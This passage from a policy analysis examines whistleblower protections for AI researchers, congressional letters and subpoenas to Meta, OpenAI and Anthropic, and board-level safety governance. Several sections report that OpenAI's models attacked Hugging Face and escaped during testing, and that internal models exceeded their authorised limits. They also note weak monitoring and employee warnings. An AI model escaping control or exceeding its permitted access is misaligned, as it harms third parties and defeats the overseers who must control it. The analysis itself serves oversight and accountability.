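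Other employees can report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model that passes a certain test of hacking skill, and then releases one, it breaks the law, and a software engineer who has nothing to do with safety may report it. Employees therefore have less to report when their company promises less or writes a vague framework.

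Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law places a moral responsibility on employees far greater than the legal responsibility it places on companies. The effect of an employee's report is also uncertain, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the reported danger breaks no law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains no whistleblower protections because an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed them. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 banned retaliation against employees who told the developer or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. Its definition of employees included contractors and subcontractors, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*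 (2026) explains.

New York staff are still protected by Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers employees, former employees and independent contractors in every industry. They may tell a supervisor or a public body about a practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They must generally try to alert the employer before going to the authorities, except in cases such as imminent danger. A court can order reinstatement, back pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages. Section 740 is better than SB 53 for many researchers because it doesn't require a minimum number of deaths.

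The Illinois General Assembly copied most of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) from California's statute. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same narrow group of covered employees, the same catastrophic-risk threshold and the same anonymous reporting channel. California's statute already requires the channel's monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as an advance on California.

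The Illinois act is weaker in one respect, because it leaves out California's rules on legal fees, injunctions and the burden of proof. It gives employees no right to sue, and the violations that the attorney general can penalise do not include retaliation. An employee would have to rely instead on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which protects any employee who tells a government agency or a superior, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger. That law provides for reinstatement and back pay.

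*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and names New York as the exception. Illinois is also an exception. But the largest American AI developers are based in California, where the general whistleblower law does not protect people who report dangers that break no law.

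### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and 22 groups later backed it in a letter, according to his *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

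The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI. The security provision would fit a case like Leopold Aschenbrenner's. He says OpenAI fired him partly over a memo to its board about weak protection against espionage. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking.

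Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and supervisors or colleagues with authority to act. An employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten or blacklist them for doing so, and no contract or arbitration clause could waive their rights. A worker who faced retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided after 180 days, the worker could take the case to a federal jury. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

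Double back pay may not cover a dismissed AI researcher's losses, because AI researchers earn much of their income in shares. Suppose a company dismisses a researcher with a salary of $500,000 and $2 million of unvested equity, and she is out of work for a year. If the court counts only her salary, she receives $1 million for a loss of $2.5 million. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, and recommends that the bill mention it explicitly.

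They also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", because they think a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and a company could cite any cosmetic response as a defence. This overstates the problem, because the bill protects an employee who "reasonably believes" she is reporting a violation, even if she is wrong. But she may not know what the company has done about the danger, and its lawyers would certainly argue about whether her belief was reasonable, so it would be simpler to delete "failure to appropriately respond".

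Gitau and colleagues make a stronger point about outside evaluators. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, so a tester paid by an independent organisation would probably have no claim if the AI developer retaliated against her, for example by cutting off her access. They propose covering anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. To show that narrow definitions have caused trouble before, they cite two senators' complaint that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

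In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would also ban retaliation against employees and independent contractors, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

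A newer bill may matter more for research on everyday harms. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced it on 9 October. The bill would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at social media companies, AI developers and other companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive and unfair business practices.

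### European and British law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and people who help them make a report. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, and she can report it inside the company or go straight to the authorities. If her employer then dismisses her, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. Contracts cannot waive these rights. Each member state writes the directive into its own law, so compensation varies by country.

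The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous online channel for reports in November 2025. For the first eight months, people who used it to report only a breach of the AI Act had confidentiality but no protection from retaliation under the EU Whistleblower Directive. The directive now covers such reports, but a researcher in San Francisco who uses the channel may still find it hard to enforce European employment rights against her American employer.

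The directive covers breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat a rule's purpose, but not dangers that involve no breach. This limit matters less for the most powerful models, because the AI Act requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ignoring a dangerous test result may therefore be unlawful in the EU, though it would be lawful in most of the United States.

British law directly protects reports of danger. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker may disclose information if she reasonably believes that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include likely danger to the health or safety of "any individual", even if the danger is lawful and affects only one person.

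A member of DeepMind's London staff could safely disclose safety research to her employer or her own lawyer. She could also disclose it to a regulator on an official list, if the matter falls within its remit and she reasonably believes the information is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator, so it is hard to know which regulator to tell. The AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate them, so a report to it might have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to reports to the press. If DeepMind dismissed her for a protected disclosure, a tribunal could award compensation without the usual cap. Her disclosure would have to contain facts, such as a model helping testers plan an attack in eight of ten trials, and not just her opinion of the company.

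### A shelved study and an ignored test

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer in California finds that teenagers who use its chatbot for more than two hours a day are more likely to harm themselves after a model update. Her managers shelve the study and leave the chatbot as it is.

SB 53's protection for reporting dangers does not cover her. The injuries happen to separate people at different times, so there is no single incident, and the chatbot is not building weapons, committing crimes on its own or escaping control. This would be true even if the study implied hundreds of deaths. To be protected, she has to report a suspected violation of the law. If the company advertises the chatbot as safe for teenagers, she can report suspected deception to the attorney general under section 1102.5. California also requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content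 that encourages suicide or self-harm, and she could report that the company has none. But shelving a study is not in itself illegal, so if the company has a protocol and has made no false claims, she may have nothing to report that the law protects.

In New York, Illinois or London, she could report the danger itself. In the EU, she would need to report a breach of law, such as consumer law or the AI Act's ban on exploiting age-related vulnerabilities. The federal bill would probably protect her too, though the company might argue that adding a link to a crisis line was an appropriate response.

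Suppose a member of a company's biosecurity team tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives expert-level help with making a dangerous virus. He tells a vice-president, who releases the model anyway. SB 53 was written for this case, and his role almost certainly makes him a covered employee. He can report the danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. His report should still explain how the result could lead to more than 50 deaths, because a high test score alone may not establish a specific and substantial danger.

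But his protection depends heavily on his job. SB 53 would not cover him if he were a contractor. If he worked on the billing system and saw the result by chance, the law would protect him only for reporting a breach of the law, such as a release that violated the company's framework.

The table compares the two cases, and adds what happens if either researcher goes to a reporter instead of the authorities.

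| Law | Self-harm study | Virus test | Telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Only if the company misled investors | Only if the company misled investors | No protection |
| California | Only if a law was broken | Yes, for covered employees | No protection |
| New York (section 740) | Yes | Yes | No protection |
| Illinois from 2027 | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| EU | Only for a breach of EU law | Probably | Under conditions |
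| UK | Yes | Yes | Under strict conditions |
| Federal bill | Probably | Probably | No protection |

### Reporters and outside researchers

American whistleblower laws for private companies usually list the people an employee may tell, and those lists rarely include reporters. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in Boeing's financial controls. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because the statute names only federal agencies, Congress and supervisors. By the same reasoning, Haugen's complaints to the SEC were much more likely to be protected than her disclosure of documents to the Wall Street Journal.

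Federal employees have broader rights. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off some long-distance flights. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015. The law that protected him uses the same "substantial and specific danger" standard as Grassley's bill, but doesn't limit disclosures to a list of recipients. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect public disclosure when reporting elsewhere has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

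EU law protects a worker who goes public if the authorities have not acted on her report within about three months, if she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. In Britain, she must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and not act for personal gain. She must usually have told her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear the consequences of doing so, and a tribunal must find her decision to go public reasonable.

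Illinois may have gone further by accident. SB 315 adds a sentence to the general Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. The neighbouring sentences cover disclosures to government agencies and supervisors, but this one does not specify a recipient. An employee could argue that it covers disclosures to a reporter, but would be unwise to rely on that because a judge might decide the legislature did not intend it.

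Disclosing findings to an outside research group can be even riskier. A private message to an evaluator such as METR is neither a report to the authorities nor a public disclosure, so even the EU's rules don't clearly cover it. Britain is the exception, because its tribunals consider who received the information and might well find a specialist evaluator a more reasonable choice than a newspaper. SB 53 would have given the dismissed OpenAI researchers little help if their contacts with outsiders went beyond what the company allowed. A 2016 federal trade secrets law has a similar limit, since it gives immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report suspected lawbreaking.

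It makes sense to protect only disclosures made to listed recipients, because an official can read a dangerous test result without publishing it, while a newspaper may not recognise which details would help an attacker. But the list is useful only if someone on it understands the report and has the power to act on it, which is doubtful in California when an AI risk doesn't involve breaking a law.

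### Leaks and opportunistic claims

Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, objected to the "Right to Warn" letter on security grounds when it appeared. He agreed that public discussion of risk mattered, but wrote that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will" and that leaks from AI developers could be dangerous. He also feared it could undermine an informal bargain in which companies let staff voice worries about AI in public as long as nobody shared secrets. Thezvi, who was sympathetic to the letter, thought its request on confidential information was "asking a lot".

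The signers had already partly answered Achiam's objection by accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. His objection to their last request was still a good one, because employees would judge for themselves whether the process had failed. It is a poor objection to the American laws and bills, which mostly cover disclosures to officials and managers.

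Officials can also leak information, so it is risky to send a state hotline instructions for making a virus. Illinois tried to reduce this risk by exempting employees' reports from public records requests. However, the exemption refers to reports made under Section 30 of the act, and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. A court would probably correct such an obvious error, but the legislature should fix it first. Employees can reduce the risk by reporting that a model passed a test of dangerous capabilities and leaving out its answers until an official with secure systems asks for them.

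Employers also worry that someone who expects to lose her job will file a safety report to make herself harder to dismiss. SB 53 gives employers some protection against this. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports, and the company can use records of poor performance dated before the report to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. A temporary injunction does not stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct.

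Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer could show otherwise. This would help honest whistleblowers whose managers avoid writing down their motives. It would also give employees who know they are about to be dismissed more reason to file a last-minute report. The case for the presumption is weaker where a law has adopted California's burden of proof, which already requires a great deal of employers.

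### Reports and cases so far

Princeton CITP reports that whistleblowers' tips accounted for about 70% of the money recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The False Claims Act, under which they brought those cases, pays them a share of the money. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward, so AI staff have less reason to risk disclosure.

Rewards can also attract useless reports. The SEC received nearly 25,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

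No comparable figures exist yet for AI. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised totals of reports from covered employees every year from January 2027. Starting in 2029, Illinois will publish a regular report on safety incidents, but its law does not require a count of whistleblowers.

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI is the best-known retaliation case over AI safety. Claims Journal reports that he sued under California law. He cannot easily rely on SB 53, because xAI dismissed him in September 2025, more than three months before it took effect. His case may show how well older California law protects someone who warned that neglecting safety would lead to illegal acts. It will probably not settle who counts as a covered employee under SB 53, which is the question safety staff in California most need a court to answer.

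## What legislative inquiries obtain

A researcher who goes to Congress can give it only the documents she has. Legislators who want the rest have to ask the company, which may be free to refuse.

### Letters, subpoenas and contempt

Any member of Congress can write to a company, but the company has no duty to reply. To compel an answer, a committee has to issue a subpoena, an order to testify or produce documents. Many House committee chairs can issue one alone, while Senate chairs more often need the consent of the ranking member, the senior member from the other party, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Ranking members and ordinary members can only seek voluntary cooperation and publicise what they learn, according to Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries*.

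Committees get most of their information without a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* describes informal and voluntary requests as "the unseen but predominant components of congressional investigations". A committee can investigate almost any subject within its jurisdiction that Congress could legislate on, but it can't do so merely to punish a company.

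Anyone who wilfully defies a congressional committee's subpoena commits a misdemeanour, but the committee cannot prosecute. The full House or Senate has to vote to hold the person in contempt, and the Justice Department then decides whether to bring charges. Either chamber can also ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

| Instrument | Who uses it | What it compels |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing |
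| Invitation to testify | A committee | Nothing, though witnesses who accept often speak under oath |
| Subpoena | A committee, usually through its chair | Documents or testimony within the committee's jurisdiction |
| Criminal contempt | The full House or Senate, then the Justice Department | Nothing directly, but the witness may go to prison |
| Civil enforcement | The House or Senate, then a federal court | Whatever the court orders |

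### Privilege before a committee

*United States v. Navarro* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., shows what can happen to a witness who refuses to cooperate at all. In February 2022, a House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol subpoenaed Peter Navarro, a former aide to President Trump. When the committee's lawyers wrote to him before issuing the subpoena, he claimed executive privilege, which protects a president's confidential communications with advisers, within three minutes. He produced no documents, gave the committee no list of what he was withholding and did not appear. A jury convicted him of contempt in September 2023, eight months after the committee disbanded, and he served four months in prison.

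The judges upheld Navarro's conviction on 21 July 2026. They held that only a president or someone the president authorises can claim executive privilege, and the trial judge had found that neither had done so. Navarro had also withheld material that could not have been privileged, such as documents about his published book. His claim that he sincerely believed the privilege applied did not help him.

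A technology company would usually rely on attorney-client privilege instead. The judges remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas "retain common law and constitutional privileges", repeating a 2020 Supreme Court opinion that mentioned communications with lawyers. But neither court needed to decide the point, so the remarks are not binding. No federal appeals court has settled whether a company can withhold legal advice from Congress, according to King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* (2026). Committees have long maintained that their chairs can overrule privilege claims, but they usually respect the claims or accept other documents instead.

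Companies can quote the judges' remark in negotiations, but the binding part of the ruling makes it riskier to refuse a subpoena outright. Suppose a Senate committee subpoenaed Meta's research on virtual reality, including every draft and every message from the lawyers who reviewed it. Refusing the whole request on the grounds that some messages contained legal advice would be risky for Meta. DLA Piper's *Congressional subpoenas* (2026) advises companies to separate privileged material from the rest and object to specific requests. Meta would probably have to produce the surveys and drafts, then argue that the messages are privileged. If the chair rejected that claim, Meta would have to hand over the messages or risk a contempt vote.

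Meta would also have to consider the plaintiffs suing it, because a company that volunteers privileged messages to a committee may lose the privilege in court. King & Spalding therefore advises clients to record that Congress compelled the disclosure. In the 1990s, the Clintons gave a Senate committee notes of a meeting with their lawyers only after it agreed that this would not waive their privilege. Such an agreement would be of little help if the committee published the messages. In the social media litigation, Judge Kang let Meta keep its lawyers' advice secret but said the plaintiffs could ask for it again if it became public elsewhere. A committee might therefore expose advice that the California courts have protected.

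### The Senate's letter to Meta

On 17 September 2025, eight days after Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage testified about Meta's lawyers, ten senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. According to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), published by Senator Blackburn's office, they asked for all internal research on safety risks to users under 13 and on the number of such users. They also asked for Meta's procedures for reviewing research proposals and reports of child exploitation, and for information on how well its parental controls worked.

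Five senators from each party signed the letter, including Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the chair and ranking member of the Judiciary Committee. Grassley and Durbin together could probably have authorised a subpoena, so Meta had more reason to take this letter seriously than one from the minority alone.

The senators published new information in the letter. They wrote that a "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review of research on subjects like suicide, eating disorders and bullying. They also cited an Instagram survey in which only 2% of parents had turned on the parental controls, and wrote that more than half of teenagers appeared to lie about their age. The whistleblowers supplied all of this, so it shows what researchers could give Congress but doesn't establish what Meta would disclose.

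Meta had already called the whistleblowers' allegations false, but the senators were asking for documents. Their published letter does not show whether Meta sent any of the research, because a reply becomes public only if someone releases it. Even a complete reply might have contained little about children under 13 if, as the researchers allege, lawyers had kept them from collecting that information. The request for Meta's review procedures was therefore more useful, because Meta would still have those procedures even if it had stopped the research.

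### Casar's letters to OpenAI

The Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat asked OpenAI for a briefing on 3 August 2026, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI had admitted within the previous two weeks that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A company has good reason to satisfy a subcommittee chair, but the public may learn nothing from a private briefing.

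A week later, Representative Casar's office (2026) published a letter from 29 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas. They asked OpenAI 23 questions, requested the public release of its logs of the attack and set a deadline of 24 August. As members of the minority, they could not compel a reply. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues also urged the Speaker of the House to arrange hearings where AI chief executives would testify under oath, but only the Speaker and the Republican committee chairs could schedule them.

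OpenAI replied to the House Democrats on 31 August but did not provide the logs. It referred them to a conference talk, a blog post and reports by outside investigators. It also said its engineers were building an automated way to shut down AI systems, a project it had already announced, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

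Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient and listed nine matters it had left open. OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, without describing them or saying how many there were. It also had not said how it classified the models' dangers before the test, or how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its authorised limits. Casar asked for full answers by 15 September.

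Anthropic, which had received a similar letter about its own security lapses, also answered only in part. It too withheld its logs and did not say how often its models had exceeded their limits, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Representative Casar's office.

Logs can expose unfixed flaws and other companies' data, so both companies had good reason not to publish them in full. They had less reason to withhold a count of incidents. A count alone would make the company with the best monitoring look the most dangerous, but the companies could have published it with an explanation of how closely they monitor their models.

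One of the 23 questions was whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of such an incident. OpenAI's August reply did not mention that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. This omission mattered most for internal safety research, but it attracted no comment at first. Casar left the question off his September list of unanswered ones, presumably because he did not know there was anything to find. The New York Times revealed the warnings at the end of September, and Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats pointed out the omission in a further letter on 29 October. OpenAI might argue that the employees were worried about monitoring in general, not an attack of this kind, but Casar still had to learn of their warnings from a newspaper after asking OpenAI directly.

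The October letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due on 13 November. Its signers asked why OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of information, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed. No reply is publicly known, though OpenAI may have answered privately.

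### A warning from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon drew a larger response from Congress, though he disclosed no withheld study. He left Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. On 8 September 2026, he wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might kill everyone before 2030, and he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him about the danger.

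Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and Republican leaders showed little urgency.

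Coxon's warning probably drew attention to existing bills more than it prompted new ones. Representative Ted Lieu was already promoting a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz mentioned a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, who had said in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while". Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

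The New York City Council invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the Council Speaker's office warned that they could face subpoenas, and the Council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit when it did not respond, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The threat of a subpoena was enough to bring in three companies, but the companies chose whom to send. Anthropic picked the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta picked policy staff, who may know much less about unpublished test results.

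The Council was considering bills that would give whistleblowers a share of fines, let injured people sue AI developers, and require outside validation of some systems. CBS News said Coxon reaffirmed his warning in his testimony.

A warning like Coxon's is a judgement about where the technology is heading, and other experts can weigh it without seeing a company's files. Anthropic itself warned of possible "existential risks to humanity" in its filing for a share sale, according to a Straits Times headline, so it was hardly hiding the general danger. Sattizahn and Savage made the narrower allegation that Meta had blocked particular studies and removed particular findings, which a legislator can check by asking Meta for the drafts. The Council could usefully have asked Anthropic which of its own test results supported or weakened Coxon's prediction, because without that question a hearing can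 become a debate about extinction that obtains no new research.

### What the public learned, and how

Legislators have often questioned technology companies without obtaining important information that came out later. The table gives three cases in which someone other than the company supplied it.

| Question from Congress | Company's answer | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: Could Facebook tell whether heavier use among teenage girls correlated with depression? | "No" | Its 2018 user survey and Project Mercury, through discovery |
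| August 2021: Would Facebook provide its studies of teenagers? | Six pages without the studies | The Instagram slides, through Haugen |
| August 2026: Had anyone warned OpenAI? | No mention of the employees' warnings | The employees' emails, through the New York Times |

Outsiders also uncovered more about the OpenAI incident than was learned through the letters. Researchers found nearly 20,000 posts that the company's AI agents had apparently left on an abandoned German website. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited these posts and asked OpenAI why it had not noticed them.

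Even an evasive answer can be useful later, because it puts the company's position on record. The school districts suing Meta now cite its 2020 "No" as evidence that it lied to Congress. Hearings also produce testimony that would not otherwise exist, such as Sattizahn's recollection, in his written answers to senators, that a Meta lawyer called her own instruction "ridiculous." In these inquiries, Congress learned much more about the control of research from the researchers than from their employers.

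The hearings have changed federal law less than public debate. After Haugen testified, Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. A later version would have required large platforms to publish independently audited reports on risks to minors. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Meta accepted an outside auditor only in its 2026 settlement with the states, after they had taken the company to trial.

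European law relies less on legislators' letters. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Next Web points out that this duty may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI says it never put the model responsible on the market. The AI Office also does not publish the reports, so the public might learn no more even if OpenAI had to file one.

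### Inquiries that don't punish research

Sattizahn and Savage date Meta's stricter legal screening to the months after Haugen's disclosure in 2021. If scrutiny caused the change, an attempt to bring research into the open left researchers less free to conduct it. Congress was probably only part of the reason. Savage recalls hearing leaks given as one reason, and Meta's lawyers also wrote of media risk. The leak, the hearings and the threat of lawsuits came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

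Legislators who ask only for damaging studies embarrass the companies that did the research. Suppose one company has found that its app disturbs the sleep of 20% of its teenage users, and its competitor has never studied the question. Only the first company would have a damaging study to hand over.

| Request to both companies | Company that studied sleep | Company that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Send us your research showing harm | A damaging study | Nothing |
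| How many teenagers lose sleep, and how do you know? | 20%, with its method | An admission that it doesn't know |
| Which studies did you refuse, stop or change, and why? | Probably a short list | A list of refusals, or a claim that nobody proposed any |

If a committee sends the second and third questions to every large company in the industry, not knowing the answers becomes embarrassing too. The committee should also ask regularly, so that the company whose documents leaked does not get all the attention. Legislators could then praise a company that found a problem and fixed it, which would give other companies some reason to look for problems.

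The third question would be the hardest to enforce. The reasons for stopping a study may be in a lawyer's messages, where a company's claim to privilege is strongest, though the committee could start with the original proposal and the date it was refused. Companies could also respond by discouraging staff from writing proposals, so a committee would need to question researchers as well as executives, in private if necessary, about studies they had wanted to do but never proposed.

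## Protections inside the company

Courts and legislators usually learn about a study long after managers have decided what to do with it. A company can protect the research by limiting its managers' power over it in advance. The strength of these limits depends on who can lift them, and most cover only one or two of a study's six stages.

### A reporting line to the board

A head of safety research normally reports to an executive who is also responsible for products. If she also has a reporting line to the board, she meets a committee of directors without executives present, and nobody can dismiss her without the committee's consent. This mainly helps findings reach the directors, because managers can no longer withhold them. She can also tell the committee that someone rejected a study or removed a finding from one. The full board can overrule her, and so can a shareholder who controls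 the board's election, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

Large American banks already have to let their chief risk officer report directly to the board. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks with this arrangement had better share returns during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. The reporting line may not have caused the better returns, since a cautious bank might both empower its risk officer and make safer loans. A bank's risk officer also has an easier case to make than a safety researcher, because she warns directors about losses to the bank itself, while the researcher may have to tell directors that a profitable feature harms other people.

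Before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees wrote to warn top executives, who were also trying to meet a launch date, about weak monitoring. It is not publicly known whether any director saw the warning.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board committee has the strongest written powers. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose along with profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) sets out these conditions.

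OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security. The business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on these matters, not shareholders' financial interests.

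Executives still make the ordinary decisions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an internal group assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe to release. The committee therefore protects the last stage of a study, when someone has to act on the result, but only if it learns of the result.

The memorandum is weaker on this point than it looks. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend the business's board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive. If executives keep a test result from those directors, Kolter would not receive it under this clause. Another clause, which could help him more, requires the business to lend the nonprofit the models and staff it reasonably needs, free of charge.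 The nonprofit's board has the final say if they disagree. The committee could use this clause to have a researcher repeat a test that managers had stopped.

The nonprofit's board could try to narrow the committee's powers, but it would have to notify California's attorney general first, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the memorandum. A more likely problem is that the nonprofit and the company share most of their directors. In October 2025, the two boards were identical except for Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Delaware required a second such director within a year. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

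The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not for Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the change, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan. But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

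The committee is not publicly known to have ever halted a release against management's wishes. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it attributed the decision to concerns its researchers had voiced (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The committee may have influenced that decision, because executives who expect a veto have reason to give way first, but the public record would look the same if the committee had never objected to anything. In the Hugging Face attack, the models escaped during testing, so a power to stop releases would have come too late. The committee could have used its broader authority over model development to demand better monitoring, if anyone had told it about the employees' warning.

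OpenAI's nonprofit board overruled management once, when it fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned within days, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An outside review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, so the episode did not test whether a board would act on a safety finding. It did show that staff and investors can get a board's decision reversed even when its legal power to make that decision is undisputed. Halting one model might provoke less resistance than dismissing a popular chief executive, though investors would also dislike it.

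### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, relies more on choosing directors than on stopping releases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the company's seven directors. The trustees elect their own successors and, according to Anthropic (2026), hold no equity in the company. They can replace directors who neglect safety, but replacing directors is a slow way to protect a single study.

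The trust's majority is also less secure than four seats out of seven suggests. One of its four seats was vacant in early October 2026 (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The founders now hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

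Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque and says it can stop company decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the trust a narrow say over model releases. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessments are good enough and whether to go ahead, then tell the board and the trust. Both bodies must approve in advance only if the decision depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because competitors' models pose it anyway.

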